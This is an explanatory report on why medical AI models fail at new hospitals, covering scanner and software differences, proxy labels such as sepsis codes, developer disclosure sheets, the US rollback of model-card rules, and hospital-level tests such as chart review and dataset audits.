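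Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It often relied on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. But when the researchers divided each image in a sample from NIH into 49 regions, the network could identify NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of them, so cropping out the markers would not have hidden the hospital. Differences in image processing or file compression could leave traces throughout an image, though the study didn't test them separately.

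A network that can identify the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia. To check, the researchers drew new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of the training patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.74 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.73 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.90 on new patients from the same hospitals but fell to 0.64 in Indiana.

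This is good evidence that the network learned to use the hospital as a proxy for pneumonia. It is less clear that doing so made the network worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana, because the Indiana set had only 39 cases and the fall from 0.73 to 0.64 could be due to chance.

### When sick patients get their own machines

The same thing can happen inside one hospital. Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 ward patients on machines of make A and 1,000 outpatients on machines of make B, and 400 of the ward patients and 50 of the outpatients have pneumonia. A model that detected only the make of the machine would have an AUC of 0.75 without using any information about the lungs. Its AUC would be 0.25 at another hospital that had the same mix of patients but used make B on the wards and make A for outpatients. The same drop would occur at the first hospital if it swapped its machines.

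At Mount Sinai, the wards used portable machines from Konica Minolta and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The emergency images were stored with black and white reversed and carried distinctive text. A network learned to tell the two departments' images apart and made no errors on 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues noticed these differences only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

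Pneumonia was only somewhat more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so the make of the machine would have been a weak predictor there. It would be a much stronger predictor at a hospital that used one make for intensive care and another for outpatients. Training a model at the hospital that will use it doesn't remove the risk, because the local data contain the same association.

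A model that relies on a shortcut can score well at every hospital and still be useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then score well wherever doctors use chest tubes but miss patients who haven't yet been treated.

### Scanner signatures in pathology

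Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue on glass slides, which a scanner can turn into digital images. A *pathology foundation model* is a large network, trained on many such images, that converts a piece of an image into a list of numbers. Developers then train a smaller classifier on these numbers for a particular task, such as telling types of cancer apart.

De Jong and others tested ten of these models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). The numbers each model produced strongly reflected the medical centre that had prepared the slide, and predicted the centre more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the accuracy of predicting the centre was 93% to 99% for all but one of the models. When a classifier built on these numbers misidentified a cancer, it tended to confuse it with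 another type from the same centre. Only one model's numbers reflected biological differences more than the centre, and only slightly.

Centres differ in their stains, scanners and patients, so this result can't show how much the scanner contributes. Pathologists can separate these effects more easily than radiologists, because they can put the same glass slide through several scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which changing the scanner altered the calibration of predictions but left the AUC largely stable. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It used consecutive slices of the same tissue with 13 staining conditions and seven scanners, and found that changing the scanner seemed to shift all of a model's numbers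 by a similar amount, in which case a simple correction might be enough.

*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested an older kind of network that looks for dividing cells in breast tumours. The network's F1 score is high only if it finds most of the dividing cells and most of the cells it flags are dividing. The average score was 0.68 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.33 when the network had trained only on images from a different one. The F1 score depends on the threshold for flagging a cell, so a new threshold might have recovered some of the loss. But dividing cells are small, and a scanner that blurred them could lower the score in a way that no change of threshold would fix.

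Differences in staining also affect performance. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* compared seven models on 14 types of soft tissue tumour. Even the best models lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several other institutions, though adding a few of those institutions' slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the loss. The study also identified the scanner as a dominant source of poorer performance. Models that summarise a whole slide were less sensitive to the scanner than those that summarise small pieces.

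Developers can also train a classifier to give similar results for the same tissue on different scanners. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used this approach to detect a lung cancer mutation, and reports better results across scanners with no loss of accuracy. But in an analysis of 20 models by Kömen and others, cited in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, performance still dropped between centres after both the stain colours and the models' numerical outputs were adjusted.

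### Two colonoscopy units with the same equipment

A model can perform poorly at a new hospital even when the equipment is the same. Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions*, tested a model trained at Sendai Open Hospital on images from Hirosaki University Hospital. Both Japanese hospitals used the same models of Olympus endoscope and video system. The classifier sorted small squares of colonoscopy images into normal background and four grades of growth, from low-grade changes to deeply invasive cancer.

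The developers had written rules to discard image squares that were too bright, too dark or out of focus before the model ran. At Hirosaki, these rules discarded squares showing growths that doctors could see clearly. Loosening the brightness rules raised the number of usable squares showing growths from 39,859 to 50,064.

The team also found that two of Hirosaki's 469 images had lost the link to the outline showing where the growth was, one of them because of extra characters in a file name. They restored both links, but the model still did badly. It classified 71% of the squares correctly, but 65% of the squares were background, so labelling every square as background would have scored almost as well. Its average sensitivity over the five classes was only 42%, and its sensitivity for superficially invasive cancer was 4%.

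Two broken links among 469 images could hardly have caused such poor results, so the correction rules out only a small part of the possible explanation. The drop in performance is also hard to measure because the test at Sendai, where the model's sensitivity was at least 97% for every class, was too easy. The squares overlapped by up to three-quarters, and overlapping squares from the same growth could end up in both the training and the test data.

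The team also trained a model on Hirosaki's images, starting from a network pretrained on everyday photographs instead of from the Sendai model. This model gives a better comparison because the team kept all squares from the same growth together when testing it.

| Sensitivity at Hirosaki | Sendai model | Hirosaki model |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 90% | 96% |
| Low-grade | 20% | 65% |
| High-grade | 68% | 42% |
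| Superficially invasive cancer | 4% | 17% |
| Deeply invasive cancer | 30% | 16% |
| Average | 42% | 47% |

The local model was only slightly better on average than the transferred one, and it was worse at finding deeply invasive cancer. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from the Hirosaki data rather than from moving the model. Hirosaki had only 11 superficially invasive cancers and 8 deeply invasive ones, too few to measure either model's performance on them reliably.

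The clearest sign of a transport problem is that the Sendai model called 62% of the squares from low-grade growths high-grade. Most of the growths at Sendai were high-grade, while most at Hirosaki were low-grade. Sendai's doctors had also taken 21% of their images at high magnification, compared with less than 1% at Hirosaki. Either difference could have contributed, as could differences in lighting or in how the two hospitals' pathologists grade borderline growths.

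### Several differences in one comparison

These studies give much clearer evidence that models can fail at a new site than of why they fail. Hospitals often buy most of their machines from one manufacturer, so comparing manufacturers usually means comparing hospitals. Sharma and colleagues used images from only the main manufacturer at each centre. They attributed Mia's higher specificity in Hungary to regional differences, but the Hungarian centre was also the only one with IMS Giotto machines. Even a much larger sample of women from the same centres couldn't separate the two explanations. That would require several centres for each manufacturer, or centres that use machines from more than one.

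| Comparison | Equipment and software | How staff took the images | Patients | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grampian, before and after the upgrade | Different software | Probably similar | Probably similar | Same method |
| English centres and Hungary | Different | Possibly different | Different | Different follow-up periods |
| Mount Sinai and NIH | Probably different | Different | Different | Different methods |
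| Sendai and Hirosaki | Same models | Different | Different | Possibly different |
| One slide on several scanners | Different scanner | Same | Same | Same |

At Mount Sinai, software searched radiologists' reports and counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The labels from NIH and Indiana were stricter. Zech and colleagues think this difference may partly explain the large gap in pneumonia rates between the sites, as may the fact that most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray. The network may therefore have learned one hospital's reporting habits as well as its mix of patients.

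Researchers can remove some differences between sites by choosing the data carefully, as Zech and colleagues did when they equalised the pneumonia rates. Alanazi and Alsharif (2026), in *Domain Shift in Breast DCE-MRI Tumor Segmentation*, did this with sample size when they trained networks to outline breast tumours on MRI scans from three groups of centres. The average Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline, was 0.68 when the training and test data both included all three groups, and 0.45 when the test group was new to the network. They used equal numbers of patients each time they left a group out, so group size couldn't explain why some groups were harder than others, but scanners, scan settings and patients still changed together.

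The type of image also seems to matter. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) tested networks across scanners in 14 settings and found that performance fell in 11. On average, the loss was greatest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and smallest for CT. Differences in the scale of pixel values may explain this order, because CT numbers have a fixed meaning while MRI has no standard unit of brightness.

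*Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) states that the two sites it compares differ in scanner, staining, tissue processing and patients all at once. Adding a small share of slides from the new site to the training data quickly improved the results. A hospital can use this method without knowing which difference hurt performance, but it then won't know which future changes could hurt performance again.

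## What developers disclose and what rules require

Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic machine than the ones in Grampian, and an outside buyer could have learned this only from Kheiron. Hospitals depend on developers for many such facts. They also depend on their equipment manufacturers, because an AI developer may not know what an upgrade to a mammography machine has changed.

### A sheet for a sepsis label

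To judge a proxy label, a hospital needs to know the target quantity, the proxy, and why the developers chose that proxy. It also needs to know how often the proxy disagrees with a reference measurement, with separate figures for each site and patient group.

The description of the label has to be precise enough for the hospital's own analysts to build the same one. The name "Sepsis-3" alone is not precise enough. In the usual version, a patient has a suspected infection if antibiotics follow a culture within 72 hours or a culture follows antibiotics within 24 hours. A patient given antibiotics 75 hours after the culture would not meet this definition, but would at a hospital whose programmers had allowed four days.

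The sheet below describes the Sepsis-3 label that Dutta and colleagues used in the Boston area, with some facts from the other sepsis studies.

| What the buyer needs | Sepsis-3 label, Boston area |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Organ failure caused by a harmful response to infection |
| Proxy label | The Sepsis-3 rule, which a computer applies to the hospital record |
| Reason for the choice | Experts could not review 198,494 visits by hand |
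| How the label is built | Orders for cultures and antibiotics, plus a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score |
| Time of onset | The culture or antibiotics (other researchers use the rise in SOFA) |
| Known error | Unknown, because the team reviewed only 35 charts |
| Error by site | Unknown; a hospital without culture results, like the one in Berlin, has to change the rule |
| Error by patient group | Unknown |
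| Overlap with the model's inputs | Possible, since doctors' orders help define the label and can also affect the inputs |

The unknown entries are useful to a buyer because they show that the model's AUC of 0.89 in Boston measures agreement with a rule, and that nobody knows how closely the rule matches actual sepsis cases there. A buyer could not learn this from a brochure that read "predicts sepsis, AUC 0.89".

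A hospital should ask for similar details about any predictor that depends on local habits, such as an order for a lactate test.

### A sheet for a mammogram reader

For processed images, the buyer needs the machine's make, model and software version, the stage of processing at which the model receives the image, and the settings. It also needs a list of the combinations the developer has tested and the threshold used. The sheet below covers Mia on the stored Grampian images.

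| What the buyer needs | Mia, Grampian images from 2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Whether the woman has breast cancer |
| Source of the labels | Cancers that the service found at screening, and those found between screening rounds |
| Machines | Five Hologic Selenia Dimensions |
| Software version | 1.7 at first, then 1.8 on four machines, each from a different date |
| Processing stage | Probably "for presentation", the usual input for commercial readers |
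| Settings | Unknown |
| Equipment the developer used | Four manufacturers' machines for training, and an older Hologic model for calibration |
| Decision threshold | 0.1117 as supplied; later 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8 |

The entry on calibration, unlike a statement that the product supports Hologic machines, would have given the service a good reason to check the supplied threshold before relying on it.

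A sheet like this also goes out of date quickly. By 2023 the Grampian machines were running version 1.10 and the service was using a newer version of Mia, so two of the entries would have been wrong. The buyer therefore needs a dated sheet, and a promise from both the AI developer and the X-ray machine's manufacturer to announce changes in advance, because the developer can't make that promise for the manufacturer.

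### What an image file records

Hospitals can fill in part of the second sheet themselves. Every DICOM image file has a header, a list of fields that describe the patient, the machine and the image. Four of these fields are particularly relevant to processing.

| Header field | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation Intent Type | Whether the image is "for processing" or "for presentation" | Which corrections or display operations the software applied |
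| Image Type | Whether the pixel values are original or derived from another image, with extra details for some types of scan | How the software calculated them |
| Software Versions | The manufacturer's name or number for the software | What changed since the last version, and any local settings |
| Convolution Kernel | The manufacturer's label for the CT reconstruction kernel | The filter itself |

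The Grampian researchers used the software versions recorded in the image files to link each jump in Mia's recall rate to an upgrade. Any hospital can list the versions in its own archive by machine and date, without help from the manufacturer. A program could also read the version before scoring an image and warn staff if the developer had never tested that version.

The fields are easy to misread, though. In the Image Type field, "original" means that the software calculated the image from the scanner's measurements and not from another image, so a CT slice made with a very sharp kernel or heavy smoothing still counts as original. Kernel labels also differ between manufacturers, and an analyst can't tell from the labels whether Siemens's B30f kernel and GE's STANDARD kernel give similar images.

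Image files may lack some of the information about how the images were processed. The Software Versions field is optional in ordinary mammogram files, as is the Convolution Kernel field in ordinary CT files. A screening centre might switch between a manufacturer's image styles without the version number changing. X-ray files can include a description of device-specific processing, but the manufacturer decides how much detail to give. Other processing details usually go into private fields, which researchers commonly delete when they anonymise images for sharing because the fields might identify a patient. A developer who trains on shared images may then have no record of the settings.

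### Audits of the documents

Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes the best-known audit of model documentation. Stanford researchers compared the documents for 12 of Epic's clinical models with 15 sets of expert guidelines, which together contained 220 separate recommendations. The results had not yet been peer reviewed at the time.

Nearly all the models largely met the dozen most common recommendations, which covered basic matters such as the model's purpose, its training data and the statistics used to measure its accuracy. But the models met barely 40% of the 220 recommendations. Only a third of the models had been tested in a setting other than the one that supplied the training data. Most of the documents did not mention tests for bias by race, ethnicity or sex, and few covered changes in performance over time.

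A typical model met about half of the recommendations in any single guideline, but only 40% of the distinct recommendations across all of them. Overlap between the guidelines can explain the difference. If two guidelines have ten recommendations each and share five, a model that meets only the shared five meets half of each guideline but a third of the 15 distinct recommendations. Developers apparently documented what most experts agree on and left out much of the rest.

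The audit is five years old and covers one company, so it can't show how the industry documents its products now. It also checked only whether a statement was present, not whether it was right. A developer could write "billing code for sepsis", which is clear but describes a poor label, and still satisfy a recommendation to define the outcome.

Six years after the release of Epic's first sepsis model, published accounts still disagreed about whether its label came from billing codes or lactate values. A hospital that relied on those accounts couldn't tell what the model's reported accuracy meant.

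Public summaries of cleared devices can give just as little detail. Most recent summaries for oximeters, for example, don't mention race or skin colour.

### Guidelines for authors, reviewers and developers

Newer guidelines cover proxies better than they cover processing. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for researchers reporting a study of a prediction model. They should define the outcome, explain why they chose it, and state how and when they assessed it and whether they did so consistently across social and demographic groups. They should also define each predictor, describe how they prepared the data, and point out any differences in outcomes and predictors between the development and evaluation data. Researchers who followed this checklist and used spending as the label for medical need would have to justify that choice.

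PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for reviewing studies of prediction models. Reviewers judge, among other things, whether the researchers determined the outcome in the same way for every patient, whether the predictors will be available when a doctor uses the model, and whether any predictor forms part of the outcome's definition. A sepsis model that takes antibiotic orders as an input and has a Sepsis-3 label should raise concern on the last point.

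Under the STANDING Together recommendations, published by Alderman and colleagues, those who release a dataset should explain where it came from, which groups are missing or poorly represented, and what biases they know of. Developers who use the dataset should check how those limitations affect their model. This could alert developers to the uneven coding of diabetes in people who seldom see a doctor, but only if somebody had noticed it.

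The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has a model card for finished products. The card has entries for the model's outcome and output, the source of its input data and the characteristics of the data used in development. It is the closest of the four to what a buyer would see, but its entries are short, and how much a buyer can learn from them depends largely on how fully the developer completes them.

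None of these documents is specific to medical imaging, and a developer could follow all four without reporting the software version of any mammography machine. Researchers describing how they prepared their data may also leave out what the manufacturer's software did to the data before they downloaded it, a problem Shimron and colleagues found in MRI.

### The American model card and its removal

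For about two years, some American developers were legally required to disclose facts about their models. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for medical record software, and hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects their payments. From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool had to provide 31 "source attributes", a list often called a model card.

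ONC's *DSI Resource Guide* (2024) lists what developers had to disclose, including the developer and the source of funding, the intended use and patients, and known risks. Developers also had to describe which patients they included in the training data, how relevant those data were to the intended setting, how well the model performed, and how often they would monitor and update it.

None of the 31 attributes covers how the developers built the training label. The closest is a description of the model's output, where a developer could write "risk of sepsis, from 0 to 100" without revealing whether the label came from billing codes, lactate values or chart review. The list also has no entry for processing done before the data reached the model.

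ONC also set no minimum level of performance and did not specify which measures to report. Developers could mark the results of external or local tests as unavailable. They had to complete the list only for tools they supplied themselves, so a hospital that added another company's model to its record system might find the fields empty. However, the software had to let authorised staff add their own attributes, which a hospital could have used to record the definition of the label or a scanner's software version.

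In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the model card as part of a much larger deregulation, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC then gave up many of its other plans, removing only 14 of the 34 certification criteria it had wanted to remove, but it still dropped the model card. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes both the model card's source attributes and a related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on December 28.

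Hospitals can still ask for the same information, but they now have to write the request into a contract. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements. ONC may return to the subject in its next set of rules, but it is unclear whether the agency will propose new transparency requirements, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

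### The FDA's draft guidance

ONC removed the model card partly on the grounds that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out that many of the decision-support tools in medical record systems fall outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, only the discrimination rules remain at the federal level.

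For tools that the FDA reviews, the most relevant document is the agency's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It covers how manufacturers should describe their data and their reference standard (the FDA's term for the labels against which they test a device) when they apply to sell a product. It also includes an example model card and an example public summary that contains a model card. If manufacturers followed these examples, buyers could compare products much more easily.

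The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and even a final version would not be binding. The FDA listed finalising it as a lower priority in one of its yearly agendas. ONC has therefore removed a binding duty partly on the grounds that the FDA is responsible, while the FDA's own guidance remains unfinished.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law comes closer to addressing the problem of proxies. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include much medical software, to examine the assumptions behind their data, particularly about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer who uses spending as a label for medical need assumes that spending measures need, and would have to state that assumption.

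The article also covers labelling, cleaning and other data preparation. The data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A company selling an American sepsis model in Berlin would have to consider that doctors there may order different tests. The wording could plausibly also cover mammography machines and their software, although the article does not mention them.

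These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some uses and August 2, 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by European safety law, such as medical devices.

Even then, a hospital may not see the developer's full reasoning, because developers record it mainly in technical documentation for regulators and the bodies that assess their products. Buyers receive instructions for use, which must include information about the input and training data only where appropriate, so a hospital may still have to ask the developer how a label was built.

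### The case against compulsory disclosure

Developers have objected to the burden of disclosure since ONC first proposed it. In 2023, the chair of a trade association for health-record software companies argued in Electronic Health Reporter that the proposal covered too many kinds of tools and gave companies too little time. She added that many hospitals write their own alerts, which vendors don't control. ONC's final rule addressed this last objection by making developers responsible only for the content of tools they supplied.

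When ONC proposed removing the model card requirement, it said it had found no evidence of a benefit to patients, according to Physicians Practice (2026). That argument is weak because the requirement had been in force for only a year, and few hospitals would have bought a model, used it and measured its effect on patients in that time.

ONC's other main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the cards. A large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards, and some replied that they were meant for the staff who choose, buy and monitor software. California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study a model's training data, and doesn't need to if a committee has already done so. Low use at the bedside therefore shows little about the cards' value, but the comments don't show how often committees used them.

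The savings are also hard to weigh. Nonalgorithmic reports a government estimate of $1.55 billion, but this covers the whole deregulation, not just the model cards. Legal 500 reports that ONC expects developers to invest the money in new technology instead of cutting prices, so hospitals could pay the same for software and take on extra work. The American Hospital Association wrote *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026) on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, and TechTarget reports that the association wanted to keep the requirements unchanged.

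A rough calculation supports the hospitals on this point. Suppose a developer needs 200 hours to document a model that 700 hospitals use. If each hospital spent ten hours getting the same facts through its contract, the total would be 7,000 hours, and some hospitals would get poorer answers. For a small company with three customers, the total would be only 30 hours, which is a reason to keep the list short for such companies.

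Trade secrets are a bigger problem for image processing than for labels. A manufacturer may have spent years adjusting its images to suit radiologists, and publishing the method would help its competitors. But neither of the sheets above contains formulas or code. Competitors would learn almost nothing about how the software works from its version or from the fact that an image is "for presentation". They would learn slightly more from the definition of a label, since choosing a good one takes skill. However, a hospital can't interpret a model's accuracy without that definition, and developers often start from published ones such as Sepsis-3.

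Some companies have disclosed more. ActiGraph, for example, published its method for calculating activity counts and still sells its monitors. But few hospitals could predict a model's behaviour from a mammography machine's full processing method. They would find it more useful to have a few hundred raw images that the manufacturer had processed with both the old and the new software.

### What a completed sheet can't show

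Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again at every update. This would preserve most of what the American rule provided, but hospitals would have to add the label definition and the processing details, which the rule never covered.

Even a complete and honest sheet describes only the developer's data. Optum disclosed that its algorithm predicted cost. A careful buyer could have seen from this that cost was a proxy for need, but not how much sicker Black patients were than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues had to link the scores to medical records to measure this difference.

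Figures from the developer's own site may not apply elsewhere. A hospital can't use a developer's estimate of how many sepsis cases receive a sepsis code to judge its own coders, but it can learn from the estimate what to measure.

Records of a tool in use can show things that a description of it would not. Nonalgorithmic cites a Medicare pilot in which companies' software checks requests for treatment before Medicare agrees to pay. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests and human review raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests the software had not. These figures show how much the final decisions depended on the reviewers. They don't give the software's error rate, because it may pass doubtful cases to people by design, and the reviewers can be wrong too. A hospital could keep a similar record of the alerts its doctors override.

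A hospital can learn from a sheet that its image processing has changed without learning how much the change matters. For example, a note that the Grampian machines had moved from version 1.7 to 1.8 would not have been enough to work out how far Mia's threshold had to rise. Kheiron had to run Mia on images from both versions to find out.

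## Tests of whether a proxy or processed input is acceptable

A hospital can learn what to test from the developers' documents, but it has to run most of the tests on its own patients and machines. It makes sense to begin with stored records, where a mistake harms nobody, and to show doctors the model's output only at the end. The table lists the tests in roughly that order.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
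|---|---|---|---|
| Chart review | How often the proxy is wrong, and for whom | Illness that nobody wrote down | Clinicians' time |
| Same examinations, two processing versions | Changes in scores due to processing | Differences in patients or labels | Raw images and the manufacturer's help |
| Dataset audit | Attributes that a model could use as shortcuts | Attributes missing from the records | An analyst and access to the data |
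| Leave-one-vendor-out validation | Poor results on an unfamiliar manufacturer's images | Future software versions | Repeated training by the developer |
| Silent running | Faulty data feeds and too many alerts | How staff respond to alerts | Months of waiting |
| Monitoring | Sudden changes after an upgrade | Loss of accuracy that leaves the number of alerts unchanged | Staff time for as long as the model is in use |

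Before it sees any results, the hospital should decide how much error it will accept. Otherwise the people who chose the model will be tempted to accept whatever error they find.

### Reviewing charts with and without the code

Reviewers can check a sepsis code for false positives by reading the charts of patients who have the code to see whether they had sepsis. They also need to read the charts of a random sample of patients without the code to find cases of sepsis that nobody coded.

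Suppose 400 of a hospital's 10,000 admissions have the code. Clinicians review 100 coded charts and 400 uncoded ones.

| | Admissions | Charts reviewed | Sepsis found | Estimated cases in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | 400 | 100 | 90 | 360 |
| Not coded | 9,600 | 400 | 12 | 288 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 102 | 648 |

The reviewers read one in four coded charts but only one in 24 uncoded charts, so each coded case they found represents four cases and each uncoded case represents 24. With these weights, about 360 of 648 cases have the code, so its sensitivity is 56%. Its specificity is 99.6%. Dividing the 90 coded cases the reviewers found by all 102 cases they found would give a sensitivity of 88%, which is far too high because it ignores the different sampling rates.

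The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is about 42% to 69%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 12 uncoded cases, so reading all 400 coded charts would barely narrow it. If reviewers read 1,600 uncoded charts and found sepsis at the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 49% and 62%. At ten minutes a chart, the smaller review takes 83 hours and the larger one 283. A faster option is to sample more heavily from uncoded patients who had antibiotics and an abnormal lactate result, who probably include more of the missed cases, and then weight the results to match the whole hospital.

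The reviewed charts can also be used to test the model. Suppose it flags 80 of the 90 coded cases and 3 of the 12 uncoded ones. With each case weighted as above, its sensitivity is (80 × 4 + 3 × 24) / 648, or 60%. The coded cases alone would give 89%.

Comparing patient groups takes more charts than most people expect. Suppose insured and uninsured patients each account for half the admissions, and reviewers read the same number of charts from each group. If 3 of the 12 uncoded cases were in insured patients and 9 in uninsured patients, the code's estimated sensitivity would be 71% for insured patients and 45% for uninsured patients. A difference that large would be a serious bias, but a split of 3 and 9 could easily be due to chance. A hospital that suspects uneven coding should therefore plan a larger review from the start.

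For a comparison between two sites, reviewers at both need the same written definition of sepsis, and they shouldn't see the code or the model's score while they read the charts. A second reviewer should independently read some of the charts to measure how often reviewers disagree. Chart review still can't find illness that nobody noticed, so groups that doctors test less often will look healthier than they are, as with laboratory values.

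For a proxy such as spending, which has no sensitivity to estimate, a hospital can compare kidney function, blood pressure and other measurements in patients with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

### Running the same examinations through both versions

The best test of a processing change is for the manufacturer to process stored raw images with both the old and the new software, and for the hospital to run the model on both versions of each image. This isolates the effect of the processing, as in the paired experiments described earlier.

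The hospital should compare results for individual patients as well as totals. Suppose the model flags 50 of 1,000 women without cancer with each version of the software, but only 30 women are flagged both times. The flagged share is 5% with each version, yet 40 women get different advice depending on which one is used.

Comparing the two AUCs isn't enough, because the AUC stays the same when every score rises by the same amount, even if the model then flags many more healthy women.

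A few dozen pairs are usually enough to reveal a large shift in scores. Measuring how many more cancers the model would miss takes far more work. If 5 of 50 cancers that the model used to flag fall below the threshold after the upgrade, the loss is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from 4% to 21%. Since fewer than one in 100 screened women has cancer, the hospital would have to pick out known cancers from its archive.

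A hospital without raw images can scan a *phantom*, an object built to imitate tissue, before and after an upgrade. This is inexpensive, exposes no patient to radiation, and can reveal changes in brightness, noise or sharpness. But the model was trained on images of people, so its score for a phantom may mean very little. A change in the phantom image is best treated as a reason for a fuller test.

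Volunteers are more realistic, and measuring them on two machines is reasonable for MRI or pulse oximetry. An extra mammogram is harder to justify because of the radiation. Positioning also varies between scans of the same person, so some volunteers should be scanned twice on the same machine. If scores typically differ by 0.05 between repeat scans on one machine and by 0.06 between machines, changing machines adds very little variation.

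When none of this is possible, the hospital can ask the manufacturer to upgrade one machine a month before the others, then compare the share of women flagged on that machine with the share flagged on the rest. Staggered upgrades in Grampian happened to let researchers make a similar comparison. This costs almost nothing, but the hospital won't learn which women the model would have flagged with the old software.

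### Auditing a dataset for shortcuts

Both of those tests start with a suspect code or software version. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, which searches for suspect attributes among everything recorded about a dataset, such as patients' ages, the clinic, or the type of scanner. It extends the approach of *Data AUDIT* (2023) from images to text and tables. It ranks each attribute on two scales.

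*Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label. The calculation uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit):

utility = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty about the label once the attribute is known

Take the earlier example of a hospital where 400 of 1,000 ward patients X-rayed on make A had pneumonia, as did 50 of 1,000 outpatients X-rayed on make B. The uncertainty about pneumonia is 0.77 bits for all the patients together and averages 0.63 bits once the make is known. The make's utility is therefore 0.14 bits, or 18% of the total. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and for the number of categories.)

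*Detectability* is how well a network can predict the attribute from the model's input. To measure it, the analysts divide the data into several parts, train a network on all but one to predict the attribute, and test it on the remaining part. They repeat this until every record has a prediction.

With X-rays, the network might predict the make of machine by recognising pneumonia, since the two are correlated. The analysts therefore train separate networks on patients with pneumonia and patients without it. They don't separate patients by label when the inputs come before the outcome, as when vital signs are used to predict death, because doing so can create false associations. Among patients who died, for example, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in patients generally.

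An attribute that scores high on both scales is a possible shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues tried the method on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.86 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.89 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.87 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.17 |
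| Sex | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.42 |

An image's height is unrelated to cancer, but it may indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. Even after all the images had been resized to the same dimensions, a network could still identify which had originally been taller.

They also estimated how much harm a shortcut could do. They added an artificial mark to the images and linked it to the label as strongly as the real attribute was. They then trained a model on these images and tested it on images where the link was reversed. When the link was as strong as for the top three attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and few hospitals would have a completely reversed link.

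In records of 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature. The estimated worst case was again a fall of up to 0.2. A missing value can be a proxy for a doctor's decision not to measure something, so this result matters for hospitals with different measurement habits. In 5,201 excerpts from doctors' notes, clinical specialty was more informative than the patient's race or sex about two of three kinds of stigmatising language.

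The method can rank only recorded attributes, so it misses the software version if the dataset doesn't include it. It also doesn't show that any particular model uses a shortcut. Skin colour had no utility in the photographs, but a model could still be less accurate on dark skin.

The audit also doesn't check whether the labels are accurate. In combined records from SickKids and Stanford, the hospital a record came from would have high utility for predicting a thrombocytopenia code. G-AUDIT couldn't distinguish sicker patients at Stanford from more thorough coding there, which would require the platelet counts.

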